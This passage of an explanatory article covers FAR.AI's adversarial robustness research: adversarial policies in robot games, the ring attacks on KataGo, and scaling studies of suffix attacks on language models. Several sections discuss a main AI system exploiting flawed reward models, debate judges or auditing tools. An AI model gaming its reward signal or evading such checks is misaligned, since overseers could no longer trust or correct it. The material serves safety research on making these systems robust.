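# FAR.AI's research on whether capable AI systems become robust

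## Adversarial attacks and the plan FAR.AI set out, 2019 to 2023

FAR.AI (written FAR AI in its early years) is a nonprofit research institute that works on the safety of advanced AI systems. It opened in 2022, and Adam Gleave is its chief executive. Among other things, it studies whether AI systems become harder to exploit as they become more capable. This depends on their adversarial robustness, which is how well they perform on inputs that someone has chosen to make them fail. Researchers also call this worst-case performance, as opposed to average-case performance, which ordinary tests measure using typical inputs.

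### Average case and worst case

Image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, includes two pictures of a cat that look the same to a person. A model labels the first correctly but labels the second, which has been slightly altered, as guacamole with 99% confidence. The speaker concedes that nobody stands to gain from this particular mistake, but the same weakness appears in machine-learning systems of every kind, including ones whose mistakes matter. Researchers first described these altered inputs, called "adversarial examples", in 2013 and have since written a very large number of papers on defences.

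Many people in AI safety nevertheless expected the problem to go away as AI systems became more capable. They thought a classifier confuses cats with guacamole because it has learned a poor substitute for the concept of a cat. A system as capable as a person would have concepts at least as good as a person's, so it would be no easier to fool. Some evidence supported this view, since classifiers first trained on a large, general dataset are more robust. If they were right, nobody would need to work on robustness specifically.

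### The 2019 robot experiments

Gleave began testing robustness at the University of California, Berkeley, before FAR.AI existed. In most earlier attacks, the attacker edited the system's input directly, pixel by pixel. Real attackers can rarely do that. Another driver can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but cannot make a building disappear from the image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could do similar damage just by behaving strangely in the system's view.

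They used games between two simulated robots, including a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a finish line. The players under attack, the "victims", came from researchers at OpenAI, who had trained them for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps by self-play, which means practice against earlier versions of their opponents. Self-play should produce robust players because it is a way to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player at that equilibrium.

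The attack froze the victim and trained a new opponent against it. Freezing simplifies the mathematics, because a player that never changes is just another part of the environment. If the game is in state s and the adversary takes action a, the next state follows

T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, v),

where T is the rule of the original two-player game and v is the action that the victim's fixed policy produces in state s. What remains is a one-player problem. The adversary looks for the behaviour that earns it the most reward over a game, and ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can search for that. The adversary never had access to the victim's internal workings, only to its actions. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

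In the running game, the adversary learned to fall to the ground and lie there in a contorted position. It won 86% of games without touching the runner. A normal opponent, which stood up and tried to block the runner, won 47%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by feeding it a fixed, typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The normal opponent's win rate rose to 78% against the blinded runner, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, and physical obstruction played no real part. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of running games. Such opponents won up to half of the games in the penalty shootout, which is easier to win without doing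 anything useful.

The attack was weaker in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse still with four-legged robots, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe. The researchers had predicted that an adversary would be weaker when it controls less of the victim's input, because it has less room to find something that confuses the victim.

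They also tried adversarial training, a defence in which the victim practises against the attack. After practising against a mix of the adversary and a normal opponent, the runner lost to that adversary only about 10% of the time, but it did somewhat worse than before against the normal opponent, which won 57% of the time. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner up. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, took the change of tactics as a sign that retraining had made the runner meaningfully more robust, but allowed that other failures might remain undiscovered.

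These victims were small networks playing simple simulated games, and none was superhuman. The experiments showed that a player can do well on average and still play terribly in the worst case, even when its training was supposed to prevent this. They could not show whether the gap between average and worst-case play closes as systems improve.

### FAR.AI and its funders

That question became one of FAR.AI's main research programmes. In an update about a year after its founding, FAR.AI described its niche as research too large for individual academics and too early to interest most companies. It planned to try several such agendas and scale up whichever worked. It used an analogy from civil engineering to explain the robustness agenda. An engineer can calculate the stress on a beam and add a safety margin, whereas AI developers train a model, run a battery of tests and hope the tests covered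 enough.

Philanthropists fund FAR.AI's work. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $625,000 for general support in December 2022, according to its grant page *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. Another of its pages, *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024), lists $1.8 million for events and outreach over two years from April 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round brought $200,000 plus a matching pledge of $719,000, with the money coming from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the grants listing on Longterm Wiki. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments from 2025 alone. The principal supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

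### Why exploitable helpers matter

Gleave made the case for the robustness work in March 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It starts with how developers try to make an AI system behave as they intend. People cannot check everything a large model does, so most proposals use other AI systems to help. Gleave calls the system that will eventually act in the world the main system, and the systems that train or check it helpers. The most familiar helper is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements of a model's answers, train the reward model to predict them, and then train the main system to score well with the reward model.

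The helpers are also machine-learning systems, and Gleave's best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit any machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task at the time. Ten years of work on image classifiers supported this guess. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier labelled 91.0% correctly. The best defence with a mathematical guarantee could ensure correct labels for only 77.8% under very slight alterations. That fell to 54.6% when the permitted alteration was three times as large, though still too small for a person to see, which was below the 62% AlexNet had managed on unaltered photographs in 2012. Language models remained exploitable after heavy adversarial training, and Gleave and others had just found that a superhuman Go program was exploitable too.

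Training rewards the main system for whatever the helper scores highly. If some bad outputs score highly, training will tend to find them, even if neither system intends this. Reward models for text were already giving high scores to gibberish, and developers had to add a penalty that kept the main system close to its starting point. Without a fix, training produces a main system that has learned to satisfy a faulty helper. This worried Gleave more than outsiders fooling the main system did. An aligned system that people can sometimes trick is not necessarily dangerous, but a faulty helper can make the main system misaligned.

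This problem is worse when the main system is more able to exploit the helper, because it has more computing power or knows more about the helper, and when its training gives it more incentive to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five families of methods on both ability and incentive. The ratings are Gleave's judgement and are not based on measurements.

| Method | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Overall risk |
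|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model (e.g. RLHF) | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (e.g. debate) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge decide. Scalable oversight gets the same high rating as reward-model training because, in both, the main system trains on the helper's verdict. In imitation learning, the main system only has to match recorded human behaviour, so there is no score to inflate, but its performance is limited to around human level. Iterated distillation and amplification aims to exceed that limit. A model that imitates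 people answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and a new model then learns from the results. The model has a strong incentive to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong, but if it does ask one, the bad answer can corrupt everything built on it.

Gleave doubted that developers would keep auditing tools separate from training. These tools inspect or test a finished model, and they look safest because they provide no training signal. But a laboratory that has spent heavily on a model will not scrap it over one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance to produce a model whose flaws the tool misses.

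### When robustness might arrive

The argument is much weaker if someone solves robustness in time. Gleave set a low bar, counting robustness as solved if attackers cannot in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could permanently trick into handing over 10% more in every trade would still meet that bar. He gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

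The 20% reflects the chance of a sudden insight, or of steady progress alongside capabilities. Gleave found it plausible that existing systems only imitated intelligence and that truly intelligent ones would lack these flaws. But he thought that, in that case, transformative AI was probably decades away, so this possibility offers little reassurance to anyone who expects it soon.

Gleave's model for a late solution was cryptography. For most of history, codebreakers kept pace with codemakers. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny. Something similar could happen with AI once a large part of the economy depends on it and AI systems do some of the research. The 35% reflects the possibility that every advance helps attackers as much as defenders. People are intelligent but can still be manipulated, as the victims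 of cults show. In that world, Gleave imagined AI systems deterring one another with threats of retaliation, much as nuclear powers do, but less stably because it is hard to tell who launched a cyberattack.

The last two figures add up to 80%, so by Gleave's estimates, developers will most likely have to align the first transformative systems using helpers that those systems can exploit.

### Fault-tolerant alignment

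This explains how he ranked the three research directions he proposed. One was to understand the problem better, partly by measuring how robustness changes with scale. Another was to invent better defences, but that field was crowded and had made only modest progress. He was most enthusiastic about the third, fault-tolerant alignment, in which researchers accept that helpers have weaknesses and try to stop those weaknesses from ruining the result. The equivalent in computer security is to restrict what each program is allowed to do, so that a break-in does limited damage.

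Developers should isolate any tool that exists only to check the main system, giving the main system no way to query it and keeping its results out of training. They can also use several very different kinds of checks, so that one may still detect an attack when others fail. A vote among similar models would not be enough, because an input that works on one often works on the rest.

A reward model cannot be isolated like this, since the main system has to learn from it, so Gleave suggested reducing the optimisation pressure on it. Developers can start from a model that imitates people and then optimise only a little. Or they can have the model produce several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which improves performance while straying less from the original model, but takes too much computation when the number of answers is large. He also suggested that developers return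 the main system to an earlier checkpoint from time to time and retrain it with the updated reward model. It would then be tolerable for an exploit to work once, provided the same one did not keep working. If the retrained system turned out very different from the old one, that would hint that the old one had found an exploit.

### Objections

Gleave raised several objections himself. Most of the evidence came from one narrow type of attack on image classifiers, which are very different from the advanced systems he was worried about. Alignment might also need less than full robustness. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing, and because of a flaw earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the flaw gives the car no reason to crash. Another objection was that adversarial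 failures look like incompetence, and incompetent systems are no great threat. Gleave agreed with the intuition but thought it missed the point, because in his scenario the danger comes from a capable system exploiting an incompetent helper.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most sustained challenge in comments on the forum LessWrong. He argued that RLHF does not need a robust reward model, because developers keep collecting human judgements while the main system trains. When the main system finds a flaw in the reward model, people mark down the resulting bad answers, and the reward model learns from their judgements. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the answers the main system is currently giving, and only until the next batch of judgements arrives. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more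 human data, and the trend was for larger models to need less. He also pointed to direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains on human preferences without optimising against a separate reward model.

Gleave came to agree that, for ordinary RLHF, the issue was mostly how much human data the process needs, and that the worst likely outcome was a model that kept moving from one exploit to the next, "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He still thought the amount of data could matter enormously. If people had to correct nearly every exploit individually, the cost might grow exponentially, and deliberate adversarial training, which works in much the same way, had never produced a robust model. He expected the problem to become serious when developers want a model to outperform people. That takes much longer training, and fresh human judgements for all of it cost too much,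 so developers rely on a reward model that the main system then exploits. He tentatively suspected that direct preference optimisation hid the problem inside the training objective without removing it.

Greenblatt replied that even then, a main system that games its reward model is merely a worse product, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Gleave answered that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while may build up some part of the system that works against its developers, and that later corrections might make that part harder to detect instead of removing it. Neither had experimental evidence on this point.

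The exchange leaves the March 2023 argument narrower than its table suggests. Greenblatt's correction loop is a good reply where people can recognise a bad answer, and in those cases a "high" risk for ordinary RLHF looks overstated. It is a much weaker reply where people cannot judge the answer, because they cannot correct the helper either. Researchers devised debate and other forms of scalable oversight for those tasks. Gleave suggested that a helper might at least learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious, which would be easier than getting every input right, though still unsolved. At the time he regarded full robustness as largely intractable, a view he revised in 2026.

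## Superhuman Go programs: the attack, the dispute and the failed defences, 2022 to 2025

The robots in the 2019 experiments were weak players, which alone might explain why strange behaviour defeated them. Researchers could test that explanation in Go, where the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones is removed when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked David Wu's KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because Go is inherently competitive and KataGo had learned from more than 50 million games against itself.

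### How KataGo plays, and how to train an opponent for it

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives each possible next move a probability. The search then looks ahead, adding one position at a time. From a position x where it is KataGo's turn, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

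Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, N is the number of positions examined so far from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has examined little. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most. How well it plays depends largely on how many positions it examines before each move, known as its "visits". Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network played like a weak professional when it used no search and became superhuman at around 128 visits.

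The adversary had grey-box access, meaning it could run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but could not inspect the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

The adversary began as a small, randomly initialized network that played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search differed from KataGo's only at the victim's turns, where it drew a move from the victim's network instead of assuming that the victim would play as the adversary would. This method perfectly predicts a victim that plays without search, but underestimates one that searches. A random player would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

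### The passing attack

The first adversary, in 2022, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the territory that KataGo otherwise controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go under which scoring is automatic and an area containing stones of both colours counts for neither player. KataGo therefore got no points for most of its territory. On average across a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a 135-point win after its last move, and KataGo then lost by 86 points.

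Critics attributed KataGo's losses to a quirk of scoring. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones could not survive and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily under that method. Some suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or been set, to play as people do. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on the rules used in the attack at least as often as on any others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off the optional features that imitate human play.

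The reply is convincing, since KataGo lost the game it was set up to play, but a bigger limitation is that the adversary had never beaten a superhuman opponent. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. The researchers also stopped the attack with a simple patch that barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

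### The cyclic attack

They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, eventually raising the victim's search to 131,072 visits. This adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing.

In one typical game, KataGo played black with 1,600 visits. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board that a good player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in turn, while drawing KataGo into connecting them in a closed ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, lost the ring and could not recover. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays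 above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

Wu suggested that the network passes information along a chain of connected stones but has no way to detect when the information has returned to its starting point, so in a ring the information may keep circulating. The network would then count the same empty neighbouring points several times and rate the ring as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they changed the colour of one stone to break a ring, without changing the best move or the fate of any group, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

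The new adversary beat KataGo in every one of more than 1,000 games without search and in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays far above human level. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits on each.

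Training this adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That is a lot for an attacker, but an earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary transferred poorly to programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People were much better at applying its strategy to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

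The adversary is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the same public server it had a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu.

### What the result means

Some readers concluded that KataGo did not deserve to be called superhuman, and one LessWrong post was titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". The evidence that KataGo was superhuman had come from ordinary play. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. To turn such results into ratings, Wang and colleagues assumed that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Their own adversary is an exception because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs.

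Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard, human robustness, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A program fails this standard if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring. KataGo is therefore superhuman on average but worse than an amateur at its worst, and much of the argument about the word "superhuman" comes from confusing the two.

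It is harder to say whether the flaw is specific to Go. Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The programs had well-known weaknesses, including trouble with "ladders", long zigzag chases that are often the first tactic a beginner learns. Wu had dealt with ladders by programming extra information into KataGo's input. Tseng and colleagues, however, argued that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in many other settings, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and playing well against ordinary opponents does not conflict in principle with playing well against hostile ones.

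The result shows that superhuman average performance does not guarantee robustness, but it does not show how common such flaws are in other AI systems. It also gives reason to doubt that a system is robust just because it has no known failures. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before an adversary found it. Pelrine's wins also suggest that attackers could develop a strategy on an open system and use it on a closed one.

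### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues then tried to make a Go program robust. Besides human robustness, they used two measures based on computing power. Training-compute robustness is the cost of finding an attack. For a program π and a chosen level p, it is

R_p(π) = the least computing power that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this number, because somebody may always find a cheaper attack. At p = 50%, the cost of training π itself is one such limit, since a second copy of π would win half the games. An attack shows a real weakness when it costs far less than that. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly π's results against an adversary improve when it gets more visits. The baseline is how quickly they improve against a copy of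 π with a fixed number of visits.

Wu had already begun the first defence, which was to train KataGo on ring positions he chose by hand. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games even when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

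Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much of this training. They report that retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as went into the defence. They don't give the number of visits for the 92% figure. Their detailed results are lower, at 65% with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536.

A second adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. But Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack is fragile and works poorly above about 1,000 visits.

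Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the retrained ring attack's from 65% to 3%. The researchers then retrained an older adversary against the May network, using less than 1% of the compute needed to train that network. The adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by building larger, oblong rings. The May network was the newest one the researchers attacked. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to test it.

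For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training a victim against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the new victim. In each defence round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Every victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it practised against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits.

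The final victim still lost to new attackers. The adversary from the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary, which won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They named it "atari", the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. The 42% and 81% were measured at different visit counts, so they do not show that atari was the stronger attack.

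**A vision transformer.** KataGo's convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so the researchers trained one to play Go from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

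| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
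| Nine-round victim | Last-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries that the researchers started from. This is why the figure for the vision transformer is so high, but retraining alone still took about 73% as much compute as training the victim. The experiment shows that a different kind of network can have the same flaw, but it is poor evidence that exploiting the flaw takes little compute.

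None of the defended programs was human-robust. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large-ring strategy, and beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits. More search protected the programs well against the gift and atari attacks, but it helped less against the strongest adversaries than it would have against copies of the programs themselves.

The compute figures from the nine-round experiment are less discouraging for defenders. Training the victims took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, and a defender who could find enough different attacks might eventually run out of new ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommended work on faster ways of finding attacks. They still judged that attackers had the advantage,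 because an attacker needs only one variation that the defender has not stopped. The networks had to learn to resist almost every version of the ring attack separately, even though people see the versions as the same trick.

### Where the flaw comes from

The attack on the vision transformer made one reader doubt his suspicion that convolutions were inherently vulnerable. He wrote "looks like I was wrong" in a comment on FAR.AI's post *Beyond the Board*, though he noted that this attack looked different. He also wondered whether the newer attacks worked by delaying the disaster beyond the reach of the search. Wu replied that the atari and transformer attacks were still attacks on rings.

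Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that only plays opponents with the same strength and reasoning has little incentive to explore strange positions, so it may settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. As the vision transformer became stronger through self-play, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, as did a small convolutional network they trained for comparison.

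Self-play cannot be the whole cause, because an independent study found that a convolutional network trained without it also misjudged rings badly. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared this network with ResTNet, which they built by alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original attack, the measured probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for ResTNet. Rings are rare in human games too, so a simpler possibility is that neither self-play nor training on human games includes enough of them.

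ResTNet's improvement also suggests that network design matters more than the pure vision transformer's results had indicated. But the adversary in those 24 games had trained against KataGo, and KataGo's own defences had looked much better than ResTNet against old attacks until researchers retrained the attacker.

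## Does scale make language models robust? Studies from 2023 to 2025

Researchers attacked only a handful of Go programs, too few to reveal a trend in robustness. Developers need to know the trend because their next model will be more capable than any that researchers have attacked. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposed measuring how robustness changes with scale, so that researchers could compare its rate of change with that of capability.

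If robustness has the shallower slope, the gap between average and worst-case performance widens as models grow, and each generation is more exploitable relative to what it can do. If the slopes are equal, the gap stays constant, so robustness improves but never catches up. If robustness has the steeper slope, ordinary scaling would eventually close the gap, although the slope alone is not enough to predict whether this would happen before models become dangerous.

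Kaplan and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a language model's performance depends predictably on its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the amount of training data and the computing power used. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's summary of its early results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) warned against assuming that robustness would follow a similar law. Some abilities get worse as models grow. For example, larger models were more likely to repeat common misconceptions.

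### How the experiments worked

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report the full study in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They describe it as the first large public investigation of its kind. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

The studies mostly used classification tasks, in which a model chooses between two labels. The models had to spot spam, classify film reviews as positive or negative, check whether two passwords matched and identify the longer of two words. They also had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations with an assistant, which is close to what a reward model does. A label is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide whether a reply was harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Small models can also do most of these tasks. On spam, the smallest model was 98% accurate before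 any attack and the largest 99%, so differences under attack were unlikely to reflect differences in basic ability.

In a seventh task, models wrote free-form replies to harmful requests. Only models with at least three billion parameters refused more than 90% of these requests before any attack, which left too narrow a range of sizes to show much of a trend.

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They are weak by modern standards, but all ten were trained on the same text in the same way, so size is the main difference between them. The researchers also tested models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a more modern family made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

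Each attack added a short string of text to the input, usually at the end. The simplest tried random strings. A stronger one used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the answer, so it needed access to the model's internals. The last searched for a string without that access. The attack success rate was the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but got wrong after it.

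To compare attackers with defenders, the researchers estimated how many arithmetic operations each used. For a model with N parameters processing D tokens (pieces of text),

training ≈ 6ND and running the model once ≈ 2ND.

The defender's compute includes both finding attacks to train on and the training itself. The attacker's compute is the amount used to attack one input. Howe and colleagues divided both by the compute used for the model's original training, known as pretraining. Every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.8 trillion × N operations, where N is the number of parameters. The compute for an attack step is also proportional to N, so N cancels out and 100 steps use the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size.

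### Size alone

Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust when judging harmlessness but not when detecting spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models had gained some robustness on easy tasks from training on text that larger models wrote.

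Chance also had a large effect on robustness. For the 2024 summary, Howe and colleagues took Pythia models with up to about one billion parameters, collected several copies of each from the last 3% of pretraining, and prepared them all for the same task. Robustness varied widely between copies of the same model, even though they should have been nearly identical. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The researchers guessed that training can settle on any of several solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs but differ greatly under attack.

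In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the early results, Gleave (2024) called the picture for these models "a mess". Even on spam, where he reported that attack success fell from about 90% to 10%, the improvement took a thousandfold increase in model size. These results don't clearly answer the 2023 test, because robustness shows no steady trend to compare with the trend in capability. They are, however, evidence against the hope that scaling alone will fix the problem.

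The result was clearer on the task with free replies, where larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think the difference arose because those models had already received safety training.

### Adversarial training

The researchers tested that explanation more directly by training classifiers against attacks. In each round they attacked some training inputs, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. They made the attacks stronger over successive rounds. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

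Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. But each round took enough extra computation that they needed more overall. A large model is therefore the better choice when attack examples are scarce, such as when people have to write them by hand. When software can easily generate attacks, a small model is better because it reaches the same robustness with less computation.

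Models of all sizes became more robust at similar rates relative to their pretraining compute. A larger model that started out more robust kept its lead but did not extend it.

Real attackers can use methods that the defender did not train against. Training on the gradient attack also protected models of every size against the weaker search attack. When the researchers moved the added string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while the smallest gained less. When they moved it to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model. The Go programs had similar trouble with new versions of the ring attack, but larger language models at least handled small changes better.

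In 2024, the team reported that training against random strings also protected models against the gradient attack, but only models with more than about 100 million parameters. They suggested that larger models had learned a general lesson, such as ignoring a suspicious ending. In later experiments, small models benefited more from this training. The attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while large models gained little. The set-ups differed, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single result about whether protection transfers between attacks.

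### If both sides spend more

Attackers got steady returns on computing power. Howe and colleagues fitted a curve relating an attack's success rate ρ to the compute κ spent on it:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a.

The left side is the odds of success, b sets the starting level, and a measures how quickly the odds rise with compute. For the gradient attack on Pythia's spam classifiers before adversarial training, a was roughly between 1 and 1.8. If an attack works 1% of the time and a = 1, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to about 9%. With a = 1.5, the odds rise about 32-fold and the success rate reaches 24%.

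Adversarial training makes each success more expensive. At a cost of only 0.001% of pretraining compute, it reduced the success rate of one attack on the spam classifiers from 50% to less than 10%. To measure the offence-defence balance, the researchers asked how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more. A simple way to write the relationship is

A = c × D^s,

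where A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's, c is a constant and s is the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the defender spends ten times as much, the attacker must spend 10^s times as much. At s = 1 that is also ten times, and neither side gains.

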